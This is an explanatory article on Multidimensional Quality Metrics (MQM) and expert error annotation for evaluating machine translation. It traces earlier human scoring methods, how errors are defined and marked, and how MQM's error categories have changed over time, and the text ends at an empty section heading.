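# Multidimensional Quality Metrics and expert error annotation in the evaluation of machine translation and text generation

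## Human judgement of translation before error annotation

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a framework for judging the quality of translations. Trained raters read a translation beside its source text, mark every error they find, sort it into a category such as mistranslation or punctuation, and grade how serious it is. A formula then turns those marks into a score. Researchers use MQM to compare translation programs, companies use it to check the translations they pay for, and developers use the marked errors to train and test software that evaluates text automatically. Similar protocols now exist for summaries and other generated text.

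When the first versions of MQM appeared in 2013, people had been judging machine translation for about half a century, mostly by scoring each sentence or ranking several translations. Translation companies, meanwhile, routinely counted errors. MQM grew out of these error counts, and machine translation researchers adopted it later, when many of them had lost confidence in their own scores and rankings.

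### Many right answers and no list of them

A sentence has a large number of correct translations, and usually nobody knows all of them. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) start from this difficulty in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a Google study that did much to bring MQM into research. One example is a German sentence in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) about whether the US can sustain its occupation of Iraq if it cannot offer the population food, health care and other basic services. A translator may write "sustain", "maintain" or "keep up"; "provide", "offer" or "supply"; and "Iraq's people", "the Iraqi people" or "Iraqis". Those three choices alone give 27 acceptable sentences without changing the word order. Some researchers have tried to write down all the correct translations of a sentence as a compact network, which took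 up to two hours per sentence.

Wrong translations differ from one another just as much. Callison-Burch and colleagues print five machine translations of this sentence. One reads smoothly but turns the question into an assertion that the US can maintain its occupation. Another has the US maintaining "its employment", because *Besetzung* can also mean the staffing of a post. A third keeps the German word order and is barely English, though a patient reader can recover the whole meaning. The smooth one would probably be the worst for a reader in a hurry, because nothing in it looks wrong.

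### Scales, ranks and a number out of 100

The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a US panel that reported on machine translation in 1966, funded an early formal attempt to measure translation quality in an experiment at Harvard. *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (Carroll, 1966) split quality into intelligibility and fidelity. Raters first read a translated sentence without the original and rated its intelligibility from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (perfectly clear). Then they saw the original and rated how much it added to what they had understood. A high rating for this "informativeness" meant low fidelity, because the translation had failed to convey much of the original's meaning.

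Carroll tested six English translations of a Russian book, three by people and three by machines. Eighteen raters knew no Russian and worked from a careful English version in place of the original; another eighteen could read scientific Russian. Each rater judged 144 sentences. Among the raters without Russian, the human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for intelligibility, and the machine translations averaged 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. Average intelligibility and fidelity were almost perfectly correlated. But individual sentences varied so much that some machine-translated ones scored higher than some human-translated ones, and Carroll advised using large samples and at least three or four raters.

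The method separated good translations from bad ones but did not record what had gone wrong. Carroll's description of point 5 on the intelligibility scale mentions poor word choice, grotesque syntax and untranslated words together. A rater who chose 5 did not note which of these problems they had found.

Later evaluations kept the two-way split under the names adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) and fluency (how good the language is). The Conference on Machine Translation used both in its first human evaluation, in 2006. The conference began as a workshop and is still known by the workshop's initials, WMT. Every year, research groups and companies translate source texts that the organisers release, and people judge the translations. A companion task tests automatic evaluators, the programs that score translations, against those human judgements. In 2007, more than 100 people spent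 330 hours making over 81,000 judgements.

WMT's judges rated adequacy on a five-point scale (all, most, much, little or none of the meaning) and fluency on another, from "flawless" to "incomprehensible". The organisers gave no rule for measuring meaning or for how many grammatical errors separate one level of fluency from the next. Judges therefore had no rule for deciding whether a translation like the "employment" sentence preserves most of the meaning or only much of it. Callison-Burch and colleagues report that many judges made up rules of thumb or used the scales only to rank translations. Adequacy and fluency scores also correlated so highly that the researchers doubted whether judges were separating the two.

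So WMT asked judges to rank translations directly. A judge saw up to five translations of one sentence, with the source and a trusted translation, and ranked them from best to worst, with ties allowed. This was the official WMT method from 2008 to 2016. Ranking is easier, but it doesn't show how much better one translation is than another. First and second place may differ by a comma or by a missing "not". The best of five terrible translations also gets the same rank as the best of five excellent ones. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) objected in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* that this made progress over the years hard to track. Judges were also inconsistent, even though the task was easier. In 2013 their agreement on rankings was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

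Direct Assessment (DA) goes back to absolute scores. The rater gives each translation one number from 0 to 100. Some raters are harsher than others, so the organisers usually standardise each score by subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. An 85 from someone who averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10 becomes 1.5. DA also suits paid crowd workers, because organisers can include deliberately damaged translations and discard the scores of anyone who fails to mark them down.

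DA replaced ranking partly because it took less time. Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, put the ranking work at about eight hours per system and the equivalent DA work at about two and a half, with closely matching results. WMT made DA official in 2017 and concentrated on adequacy.

Google had its own scale, which Freitag and colleagues call the Scalar Quality Metric (SQM). Raters give each segment a whole number from 0 to 6, with the rest of the document in view. The even numbers have descriptions, which give raters more guidance than a bare 0 to 100 scale. A 6 means perfect meaning and grammar, a 4 means most of the meaning with a few grammar mistakes, a 2 means some of the meaning with significant parts missing, and a 0 means nonsense.

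Still, if the occupation sentence gets 62 out of 100, or a 4, a developer who wants to improve the program cannot tell whether it chose a wrong noun or scrambled the verbs, and another rater who would have given 80 has nothing specific to dispute. Freitag and colleagues argue that anyone who scores or ranks translations is already noticing errors, and that raters may as well write them down. Different users can then derive different scores from the same marks, depending on which errors matter to them. A more urgent reason to mark errors was that crowd workers' scores ranked good systems quite differently from professional translators' error marks.

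### Segments, systems and references

In all these protocols, raters judge one segment at a time. A segment is a sentence in older test sets, and often one or more paragraphs since 2025. A system is any translation program, language model or human translator whose translations are being compared. A segment-level score is for one system's translation of one segment, and a system-level score is normally the average of that system's scores over all segments. The scores below are invented, and the last column shows scores from an imaginary automatic evaluator.

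| System | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | System-level human score | Automatic evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 90 | 80 | 0.82 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 75 | 75 | 0.74 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 65 | 65 | 0.77 |
| D | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 0.60 |

The human scores order the systems A, B, C, D and the evaluator orders them A, C, B, D. Kendall's tau measures how well two such orders match. Take every possible pair of systems, count the pairs that both orders arrange the same way (C) and the pairs they arrange in opposite ways (D), and compute, when there are no ties,

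tau = (C − D) / (number of pairs).

Four systems make six pairs. The two orders agree on five and disagree on one, B against C, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Tau ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones. It does not account for the size of the gaps between systems, so swapping two nearly equal systems lowers it as much as swapping two very unequal ones.

Segment 2 alone ranks the systems B, C, A, D. This ranking has a tau of only 0.33 with the system-level human ranking, which is one reason evaluators need many segments to compare systems. Segment-level evaluation also differs from system-level evaluation, because a program can be right about which system is better overall and wrong about which of two particular sentences is better.

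In reference-based evaluation, a human rater or a program compares the new translation with a reference, which is a trusted translation of the same source. In reference-free evaluation, the rater or program has only the source and the new translation. At WMT in 2020, crowd workers checked translations into English against a reference, while researchers and translators checked translations from English against the source.

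References let raters judge a translation without knowing the source language, but they bring back the problem of many right answers. A fair translation of the occupation sentence, "Is America able to keep up the occupation if it has no food, medical care or other essential services to offer Iraqis?", shares nine words with WMT's 20-word reference, while the nearly unreadable output in German word order shares fifteen. BLEU, for years the standard automatic evaluator, counts the words and word sequences that a translation has in common with a reference, so it can score a bad translation above a good one. People who judge against a reference may also mark down a correct translation for differing from it.

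Translation companies have a more practical objection, which is that commercial work usually has no reference to compare with. Mariana, Cox and Melby (2015) point out in *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework* that a client who already had an acceptable translation would not be ordering one. Somebody therefore has to read the translation itself.

### Counting errors in the translation industry

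Traditionally, a bilingual reviewer judged a translation by their own opinion. Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014), in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, give the example of an English text translated into Korean, which has many levels of formality. If the client has not specified one, one sensible reviewer may call the translation very good and another inadequate.

From the late 1990s, companies tried to replace opinion with lists of error types. The best known was the LISA QA Model, a list of 25 types from the Localization Industry Standards Association (LISA), a trade body for firms that adapt software and manuals to other languages. SAE International's *Translation Quality Metric* (2001), usually called SAE J2450, gave carmakers a shorter list of seven, including wrong terms, omissions and misspellings. Under either model, the reviewer assigned each error a type and a severity,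 so that "recieve" for "receive" counted for less than a "not" missing from a safety-critical instruction. The weighted count became a score, typically a percentage, and a client could demand, for example, at least 99%.

Raters using SAE J2450 and the LISA model already did most of what MQM raters do, but these models often did not suit the texts being evaluated. SAE International designed J2450 for automotive service information and warned that it did not measure style, which made it unsuitable for owner's manuals or marketing. Companies used it for other kinds of text anyway. The LISA model tried to cover everything, so its users kept altering it until their scores were no longer comparable. Lommel and colleagues note that a translation scoring 99% under one model might score 93% under another. Some firms also kept using a metric made for one old project out of inertia.

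### MQM as a kit for building metrics

LISA was drafting a customisable successor when it closed in 2011. Arle Lommel, who had worked there, took the idea to the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), where the EU-funded QTLaunchPad project began in 2012. A follow-up project, QT21, continued the work until 2018. *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (Lommel, Burchardt and Uszkoreit, 2013) describes how the QTLaunchPad team compared more than twenty existing metrics, including the LISA model and J2450, and merged their error types into one hierarchy, which had 108 types in November 2013.

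The team called the list of 108 types a "master catalog". It didn't intend anyone to use them all, and expected most users to pick no more than twelve. They choose types based on the specifications, meaning what the client and the translator have agreed the text is for. An omission is normally an error, but subtitles have to leave things out to be readable, so a metric for subtitles can ignore most omissions. A metric for service manuals might leave out style, while one for advertisements would rank it near the top.

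QTLaunchPad's *Multidimensional Quality Metric Quality Issue Types* (2013) works through a case in which a software company machine-translates support pages on demand. The resulting metric covers unintelligible text, mistranslation, untranslated text, wrong terminology and misspelling, but not grammar. A clumsy page that solves the user's problem passes this metric but would fail one for a printed brochure.

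Two MQM metrics share a vocabulary, so people can compare results where the metrics overlap, but the total scores are comparable only if the categories and weights match. An MQM score therefore means little unless the reader knows which metric produced it. The MQM scores in most machine translation research use the categories and weights that Freitag and colleagues proposed in 2021.

### Who uses expert error annotation

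Research campaigns are the most visible users of error annotation. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in English-to-German and Chinese-to-English output from ten WMT 2020 systems, a count that includes human translators. WMT has since added error marking to its own evaluations, and in 2026 its raters used a simplified protocol without error categories.

Buyers and sellers of translation care more about risk. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (2024) lists legal, financial, reputational and health-related harm among the possible results of a bad translation. By 2018, DFKI had merged MQM with an industry association's error list, and Lommel (2018), in *Translation Quality Standards*, named Microsoft, eBay, Mozilla and the translation company Lionbridge among the adopters of the merged version. Public bodies have related schemes. Transius,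 a research centre in Geneva, based a framework for international institutions partly on MQM. It has 14 error types and assigns penalty points per 1,000 words of source text. Teachers have tried MQM as well. Mariana and colleagues had nine novice raters use it to grade 29 student translations and compared their marks with those of two certified experts.

Developers of automatic evaluators need the annotations as data. In 2020, some were already using MQM labels to train COMET, a neural network that scores translations. Others keep the expert annotations out of training and use them to test how closely finished evaluators match the experts.

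## What counts as an error and where it is marked

In MQM, an error is a place where a translation fails to meet the agreed specifications. A community group at W3C, the web standards organisation, maintains definitions of MQM's terms, and its *MQM Terminology* defines an error as a "violation of a rule of good writing or good translation according to specifications".

Whether a wording is an error can therefore depend on the client's specifications. QTLaunchPad gives the example of an English "contract" translated into German as *Vertrag*. This is the usual word, and in most texts nobody would mark it, but it is an error if the client's database of legal terms requires *Auftrag*. Specifications can even make a faithful translation wrong. Some American products come with notices about the rules of the FCC, the US communications regulator. A client selling in Europe may want the translator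 to replace these with the European CE notices, and a perfect translation of the FCC notice is then an error that could cause legal trouble.

Specifications can also make a departure from the source correct. An English article about Hungary may explain that Hungarians put the family name first. A translator into Hungarian can omit the explanation without error, because educated Hungarian readers already know this. *Assessing Translation Quality with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)* (Lommel and Melby, 2015) describes a Caribbean translation institute that wanted agricultural standards in simpler language than the originals, to suit their users' education. Keeping the original's formal style would have been an error.

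Lommel and Melby conclude that if a supposed problem breaks no specification, either it isn't a problem or the specifications were inadequate. The second possibility matters because nobody writes down every requirement. W3C also counts needs and expectations that are "generally implied", so a client doesn't have to ask for correct spelling. In research there is usually no client, so the rater has to supply most of the specification. Freitag and colleagues mention the question of whether a German translation should turn "1 inch" into "1 Zoll", "1cm" or "2.54cm". A company could settle this with one line about metric units, but Google left it to its raters.

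### Issues and preferences

W3C's terminology distinguishes an error from an issue, which is a potential error that no human evaluator has examined yet. Software usually finds issues, and may report, for example, that a glossary term is missing from a translation. A person then checks the sentence and counts an error if the translation uses a wrong term, but not if it uses a pronoun in its place because the target language's grammar requires one.

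Preferences aren't errors either. A rater may think "begin" sounds better than "start", and Google's raters can record such an opinion with a neutral severity, which carries no penalty. The translation industry's own standard, ISO's *Translation services* (2024), ties the classification of errors to the specifications for the evaluation. *What is ISO 5060 2024*, from the British association of translation companies ATC, explains that this means evaluators should not classify errors by their own preferences or stylistic choices.

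### How Google's raters mark a text

Freitag and colleagues kept their instructions short because their raters were professionals who had used MQM before. The rater sees each segment beside its source, within the full document, and works through the document in order, going back to revise earlier marks if necessary. Whether a translation counts as an error depends on whether it works in the document, even if it looks doubtful alone or would be fine elsewhere. For instance, "it" can be a good translation of the German *sie*, but not when *sie* refers to a woman mentioned in the previous sentence.

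For each error, the rater highlights the words concerned and chooses a category and a severity. The highlighting should be as fine as possible, so two mistranslated words in a sentence count as two errors. If the same stretch of text has several errors, such as a word that is both wrong and misspelled, the rater records only the most severe. If they are equally severe, the rater chooses the category that comes first in the list, which begins with accuracy.

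When an error such as an omission leaves nothing to highlight in the translation, the rater highlights the missing phrase in the source. Raters mark mistakes in the source text itself separately, as "source errors". If a typo in the source has led to a wrong word in the translation, the rater marks both, so the wrong word still counts as a translation error. Freitag and colleagues ignored source errors when they computed scores, but researchers could use the marks to discard badly garbled source sentences.

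A rater marks at most five errors per segment, choosing the most severe, and source errors don't count towards the five. The cap limits the influence of long segments, but it also means that a segment with nine major errors is recorded as having five. This matters more for paragraph-length segments, where a sixth error is much more likely than in a single sentence.

When a translation is so garbled or unrelated to the source that the rater can't pick out separate errors, the rater marks the whole segment as "Non-translation" and marks nothing else. Freitag and colleagues added this option after a pilot run.

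### Marking a three-word sentence

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) use a short example in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* to explain what the automatic evaluators in their task have to do. The Italian source is "Non parliamo italiano" and the translation is "I don't speak Spanish!" They give the translation an illustrative score of 25% and correct it to "We don't speak Italian."

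The translation has the wrong person, the wrong language and an exclamation mark that isn't in the source. Three careful raters could still mark it differently. The raters in this table are invented.

| Rater | Wrong person | Wrong language | Exclamation mark | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | "I" | "Spanish" | "!" | 3 |
| Second | "I don't speak" | "Spanish" | neutral comment | 2 |
| Third | "I" | "Spanish!" | no separate mark | 2 |

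The first rater follows Google's instructions most closely. The second is thinking about the Italian verb *parliamo*, which means "we speak" and has the "we" in its ending. English needs two words, with "don't" in between, so this rater highlights 13 characters where the first highlighted one, although both noticed the same mistake. The second rater also treats the exclamation mark as a matter of taste, perhaps because the speaker is already shouting in the previous sentence. The third highlights "Spanish!" as one span and then applies the rule that one stretch of text gets one mark, so the punctuation error goes unmarked.

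Google's scoring does not depend on the length of a span, so marking an error with 1 character or 13 gives the same score. The length does matter when someone uses the spans to check whether a program has located an error correctly. The number of errors affects both the score and this check.

Real raters differ in the same ways. In *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation*, Lommel, Popović and Burchardt asked professional translators to mark the shortest span that contained each error. One Spanish sentence said that a student "había sido" (had been) to Eton instead of "había ido" (had gone). One translator marked *sido* and another marked *había sido*, perhaps because they saw the verb as a unit. The same sentence had "un primer año estudiante de PPE", which copies the English order of "first-year student". Spanish allows both *estudiante de primer año de PPE*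 and *estudiante de PPE de primer año*, so whether *de PPE* belongs in the span depends on which correction the rater has in mind.

The sentence also used *Es* for "You're", and only one of the three translators marked this as an error. Lommel and colleagues found three ways to explain it: a mistranslation, since *es* means "is"; a missing *usted*, the formal "you"; or a verb that doesn't agree with an unspoken *tú*, the informal "you". Their rule was to choose the first category in the list that fits, which gives mistranslation, but the translator who marked the error had chosen agreement.

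Better instructions and a second review can both help with some of this. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, 2026), raters reviewed and edited existing marks, which improved mostly because the reviewers found errors missed in the first pass. Popović compared several raters' marks on the same texts and found that clearly defining the quality being judged can improve agreement. But for phenomena that run through whole phrases, such as negation, Popović concluded that some disagreement is inherent in the task.

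### Repeated errors, shared causes and the wrong variety

Suppose a translated manual calls a valve a "tap" 40 times. The translator made one bad decision, which a search-and-replace would probably fix, but the reader keeps meeting the wrong word. Google's instructions make no exception for repetition, so its raters would mark each one. Commercial evaluators don't have to count every repeat in full. W3C defines recurring errors as errors with the same category and the same wrong text, and for certain categories it lets evaluators give the repeats a reduced count. The translation software company Smartling goes further in one of its error lists, according to its *What is MQM*. Raters tag repeats separately, and the repeats are neutral by default, which raters can't change. Counting every "tap" makes more sense for measuring how much trouble the reader will have than for judging the translator's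 competence.

A single mistake can also produce several errors. If a program assumes that the engineer in "The engineer said she was tired" is a man, it may translate the sentence into French as "L'ingénieur a dit qu'il était fatigué". *Il* should be *elle*, and *fatigué* should be *fatiguée*. A rater who marks every wrong word finds two errors. Another may mark only the pronoun, because *fatigué* agrees with *il*. W3C records a "root cause" for each error, separately from its category and severity, so an evaluator can see that two errors came from one wrong assumption, or that a dozen came from a faulty glossary. Google's raters record only the category and severity, not the cause.

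A translation in the wrong variety of a language is harder to mark. Lommel and colleagues put the target language and locale first in their list of things to specify, so such a translation clearly breaks the specifications. In 2025, for example, WMT asked for translations into Egyptian Arabic. A program might return fluent Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, and get every fact right. One rater could mark each word that an Egyptian would say differently, and soon reach five errors. Another could highlight the whole segment once and call the error "other", since "non-translation" doesn't really fit text that is neither garbled nor unrelated to the source. The raters would agree about what is wrong, but their error counts would be very different. Lavie and colleagues list output in the wrong language among the new problems that came with using language models for translation,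 so this case is no longer unusual.

### Free translations

*Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Issue Types* (Lommel, Burchardt and colleagues, 2018) lists "overly literal" as a kind of mistranslation. QTLaunchPad gives the example of the Hungarian idiom *Tele van a hocipőd?*, which means "Feeling overwhelmed?" Translating it word for word as "Are your snow boots full?" is an error. QTLaunchPad also warns reviewers that an apparent error may not be one if the translator did it deliberately and appropriately.

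The definition works for idioms, but it can be hard to say where the error is. In *Beyond Literal Mapping*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,530 human scores for translations between Chinese and English of social media posts, culturally specific texts, poetry and literature. They decided against MQM and had their raters, all with degrees in translation, use a five-point scale instead. The researchers thought that translations of slang or cultural allusions usually fail because the translator has misunderstood the whole sentence, so the error affects all of it and any choice of span is highly subjective.

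This was their reason for choosing a scale, not a result of trying both methods. Scoring these texts was also difficult. At least two raters scored the ten translations of each source text, and the researchers sent the text back if any two raters' scores had a correlation below 0.7. They sent back 22.2% of the texts and discarded those on which the raters still could not agree. The correlations of over 0.9 reported for the finished dataset therefore come partly from this filtering. Their objection to spans is still reasonable, because if a translator has missed the joke in a post, highlighting the entire post adds little to a low score.

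### Error marks and excellent translations

A broader objection is that counting errors gives no credit for excellence. In Google's version of MQM, the best possible score is zero. A dull translation of a poem and a brilliant one both get zero if neither contains an error, and a single error in the brilliant one would make it score worse than the dull one.

The first version of MQM let a translation score above 100 if its source was badly written. Lommel and colleagues subtracted the source text's penalties for fluency errors from the translation's penalties. If the source had 3 penalty points for bad writing and an accurate translation had only 1, the score was 100 − (1 − 3) = 102. This rewards a translator for repairing a bad original, but an excellent translation of a well-written source still can't score above 100.

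Marking errors can protect unusual translations. Freitag and colleagues included a German translation, Human-P, that linguists made by paraphrasing an existing translation as much as possible, changing both words and sentence structure. Human-P ranked last of ten in WMT's original evaluation but third under MQM, behind the two other human translations and ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues suggest that raters who only give a score can mark a translation down for being unfamiliar, whereas MQM raters have to highlight an actual error.

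The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a separate group of professional translators using Google's 0 to 6 scale also ranked Human-P third. Choosing professional raters may account for much of the improvement. Freitag and colleagues point out that the gap between Human-P and the machine translations was wider with MQM, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

Specifications can also answer part of the objection. If an advertisement's specifications require it to persuade people, a flat translation fails to meet them even if every sentence is correct, though the rater may again have no particular words to highlight. Lommel and Melby, who helped design MQM, also allow evaluators to judge a text as a whole instead of marking errors. The Caribbean institute first graded each translation this way, from A to E for accuracy, terminology and fluency, and kept detailed error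 marking for borderline translations and spot checks.

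## The hierarchy of error categories

After highlighting an error, the rater chooses its type. MQM's error types form a tree, with seven broad dimensions at the top and more specific types below them. This table sorts examples from QTLaunchPad's 2013 list under the current dimensions.

| Dimension | What belongs there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | Wrong or inconsistent terms for a specialist field or an organisation | A German text calls the "dog", a part of a hurdy-gurdy, a *Hund* (the animal) instead of a *Schnarre* |
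| Accuracy | Differences in meaning between source and translation | A warning not to give more than 200 mg of a medicine becomes a warning not to give less |
| Linguistic conventions | Grammar, spelling, punctuation, unintelligible text | "They was expecting a report" |
| Style | Wrong register, awkward or unidiomatic writing | A German legal notice addresses the reader as *du* instead of the formal *Sie* |
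| Locale conventions | Local formats for dates, numbers, addresses and so on | An English text has "2012-06-07" where readers expect "06/07/2012" |
| Audience appropriateness | Content that doesn't suit its readers, however well translated | An advertisement for Sweden mentions offers available only in Germany |
| Design and markup | Layout, fonts, formatting tags, links | A German label runs off the edge of a dialogue box |

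The category names have technical meanings. As *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* explains, "accuracy" means that the translation corresponds to the source, not that it is true. If a brochure wrongly claims that a car has a sunroof, an accurate translation repeats the claim.

Accuracy includes types such as addition, omission and mistranslation, and mistranslation includes narrower types such as "false friend" and "MT hallucination". Translating the Italian *simpatico* (likeable) as "sympathetic" is a false friend error, because the two words look alike but mean different things. Other dimensions are subdivided in the same way. *XToM* (2025), for instance, lists seven types under locale conventions, including telephone numbers and keyboard shortcuts. The complete hierarchy is called MQM-Full. Most users start from MQM-Core, a ready-made selection with all seven dimensions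 and their most widely used types.

### Choosing the level of detail

The same error can be correctly labelled at different levels of the hierarchy. A rater with the full list can label "sympathetic" as a false friend. With a shorter list, the same rater would call it a mistranslation, and with the shortest, an accuracy error. QTLaunchPad tells raters to choose the most specific type that applies, and to move up a level if they can't tell which subtype fits. "Other" is only for errors that fit nowhere else in the tree.

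A metric's designer can also remove branches from the hierarchy. The 2018 list on the W3C page *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group* allowed a metric to have as few as two error types, accuracy and fluency. *Preliminary Stage*, an MQM tutorial, assigns this choice to the translation project manager.

Users can also add their own error types. W3C counts a typology as MQM-compliant if it is a subset of MQM's types, with or without valid user additions. QTLaunchPad allows additions that give more detail or cover new kinds of error, but not ones that replace existing categories.

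The hierarchy lets evaluators compare metrics with different levels of detail. Suppose one company's raters find 12 mistranslations in a manual, and another's find five false friends, four wrong numbers and three overly literal translations in a manual of the same length. These are all types of mistranslation, so the second company also has 12. But if only one company counts omissions, it has to exclude them before the two can compare their accuracy totals. W3C also warns that a score based on only some of the categories looks better than it should unless the formula compensates.

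The effect of removing a category also depends on what raters do with the errors that belonged to it. QTLaunchPad's metric for support pages leaves out grammar, so grammar errors disappear from its results. But if a metric has no terminology category, raters may well mark a wrong term as a mistranslation, which raises the number of mistranslations.

### Three versions of the list

TAUS, the Translation Automation User Society, is the industry association that helped DFKI merge its typology with an existing error list. The result, DQF-MQM, is a subset of MQM for software localisation, named after TAUS's Dynamic Quality Framework. The MQM Council, a volunteer group of experts that has developed MQM since 2016, later revised this subset into MQM-Core. Google's researchers made their own selection from MQM for the 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues.

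| | QTLaunchPad, September 2013 | Current MQM | Google, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main branches | Accuracy, fluency and verity, with optional design, internationalisation and compatibility | The seven dimensions above | Accuracy, fluency, terminology, style, locale convention |
| Selection for general use | A core of 19 types | MQM-Core, revised from DQF-MQM | The whole list is a selection for research |
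| Wrong term | Accuracy | Terminology | Terminology |
| *du* for *Sie* | Fluency | Style | Fluency |
| Wrong date format | Fluency | Locale conventions | Locale convention |
| Offers that readers can't use | Verity | Audience appropriateness | No specific category |
| Text running off a button | Design | Design and markup | No specific category |
| Hopelessly garbled segment | Fluency ("unintelligible") | Linguistic conventions ("unintelligible") | "Non-translation" |

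The 2013 list had few main branches, so fluency included style, register and local formats. By 2018, terminology, style and locale conventions had become separate dimensions. The W3C MQM Community Group's *MQM Top Level (2020-06-06)* (2020), a revision of the DQF subset, moved grammatical register from fluency to style and discouraged "inconsistency" as a type. It also reclassified translations wrongly reused from a database as a root cause rather than an error type. Fluency has since become "linguistic conventions" and verity "audience appropriateness".

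Google's list leaves out design, which hardly matters for the plain text that WMT's raters see. Its only type under style is "awkward", whereas current MQM distinguishes awkward, unidiomatic and inconsistent writing, among others.

These changes affect comparisons between studies. A wrong term counts as an accuracy error under the 2013 list but not under the other two, and using *du* instead of *Sie* is a fluency error for Google's raters but a style error under current MQM.

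### The state of the standards

MQM is not an official standard. The W3C MQM Community Group works on W3C's website, but its 2018 list carries a notice that the list is neither a W3C standard nor on track to become one. The group now aims to update MQM for language models, support extensions for particular languages, and act as a clearing house where users can declare which error types they have selected. The 2018 list's licence allows anyone to implement MQM and say so, but people who change the list's content must rename their version.

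ASTM, an American standards organisation, has been working since 11 June 2014 on a formal standard, the *New Practice for Analytic Evaluation of Translation Quality* (working number WK46396). ASTM gives the draft's status as going to the next ballot level. The page for ASTM's *Subcommittee F43.03 on Language Translation* still lists it as "Proposed New", alongside a separate proposal for evaluating translations as a whole. According to *Preliminary Stage*, the draft requires a metric to have a suitable selection of error types, a scoring model, and a way to decide whether the translation passes.

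ISO published the first edition of ISO 5060 in February 2024, with separate clauses on the error typology, the weights of error types, severity levels and repeated errors. The standard covers human translation and machine translation, whether post-edited or not. It offers guidance for human evaluators, and ISO kept it as simple as possible so that many kinds of user could apply it.

### Errors that fit more than one category

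In *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2018) had two raters mark errors in machine translations from English into Croatian. They found that the distinction between accuracy and fluency looks obvious at first but is often unclear in practice. They classify the same kind of error differently in two of their own examples. If a system translates "The cats walk" with a singular noun and a plural verb, as in "The cat walk", they call it an error in number agreement. If it does the same to "websites provide", they call it a mistranslation, because the English plural shows that the noun should be plural. The MQM guidelines support the second decision, since accuracy takes priority when the source contains the necessary information, but the same reasoning applies to "cats", which is also plural in the source.

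Terminology and mistranslation overlap whenever the wrong word is a technical one. The W3C MQM Community Group's rule is to choose terminology if the translation would be reasonable elsewhere but is wrong for a particular field or organisation. Translating a hurdy-gurdy's "dog" into German as *Hund* is a terminology error under this rule, because *Hund* is normally the right word. A rater who doesn't know the instrument may notice only that an animal seems out of place in the sentence and mark a mistranslation. If both labels seem to fit, QTLaunchPad chooses terminology, which it lists before mistranslation, while Google chooses mistranslation, because it lists everything under accuracy before terminology.

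An error in a date can also be either a mistranslation or a breach of local convention. QTLaunchPad gives the example of a German "09.02.09", meaning 9 February, translated into English as "September 2, 2009". This is a mistranslation because the English names a different day. If the translation gave the right day in an unfamiliar format, it would only breach local convention.

The 2020 list describes fluency errors, such as those in grammar, as "binary", meaning that established norms determine whether something is wrong. For style, raters need guidance to decide whether something is an error at all. "They was" is wrong in standard English whatever the client wants, but a passive sentence is an error only if the company's style rules forbid passives, as in one of QTLaunchPad's examples. The German *du* is harder to place because a sentence that uses it can be grammatical and still be rude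 to the reader.

Punctuation can change the meaning of a sentence. Suppose a Spanish leaflet tells patients who take aspirin to call the clinic, and the English version reads "Patients, who take aspirin, should call the clinic." The commas turn an instruction for some patients into one for all of them. The English is correctly punctuated on its own, so a rater can find the error only by comparing the two versions. QTLaunchPad excludes such errors from fluency, so this is an accuracy error, although deleting two commas would fix it. The choice of category can also affect the score, because Google gives minor punctuation errors a smaller penalty than other minor errors.

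QTLaunchPad doesn't always apply this rule strictly. One of its examples of a wrong local format is a German text with "123,456" instead of "123.456". Germans use a comma as the decimal point, so a reader may think the figure is just over 123 rather than over 123,000. "Number", a type of mistranslation, would describe this error at least as well as "number format".

### A theory of quality or a filing system?

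The hierarchy has always held some categories that were not meant for regular use. In 2013, its compatibility branch contained 16 items, including deadlines, covers and book spines, that came from older metrics, mainly the LISA QA Model. QTLaunchPad discouraged people from using these items and kept them only so that companies could express their old metrics in MQM's terms.

Each of the three core branches in the 2013 list covers a different relationship. Accuracy is about how the text relates to its source, fluency is about how it relates to its language, and verity is about how it relates to the world it describes. QTLaunchPad's test for fluency follows from this division, and is whether a rater can find the error without the source.

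The current seven dimensions are based on different principles. A rater can find an accuracy error by comparing the translation with its source, a terminology error by checking a glossary, and a design error by looking at the page. A wrong term can be both an accuracy error and a terminology error, so the dimensions overlap and raters need tie-breaking rules.

The dimensions also suit errors that a rater can mark at a specific place in the text. W3C's terminology defines cohesion (the grammatical links between parts of a text) and coherence (whether the text makes sense as a whole) as features that extend beyond single segments. None of the seven dimensions is devoted to them, and ISO 5060 covers them in an annex.

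In MQM, quality means meeting the translation's specifications, and the error hierarchy mostly gives people a common set of names for the ways a translation can fall short of them. How well the hierarchy classifies errors depends on whether the texts resemble those its designers had in mind.

*A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) uses its own error tags, developed during annotation, instead of MQM-Core. The researchers found MQM-Core mainly suited to organisational and technical writing, where terminology and set conventions are central. They were studying transcribed spoken dialogue, where translations often go wrong in nuance, emotional tone or idiom. They also wanted to find recurring patterns of error and did not need a score.

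### Categories for particular languages

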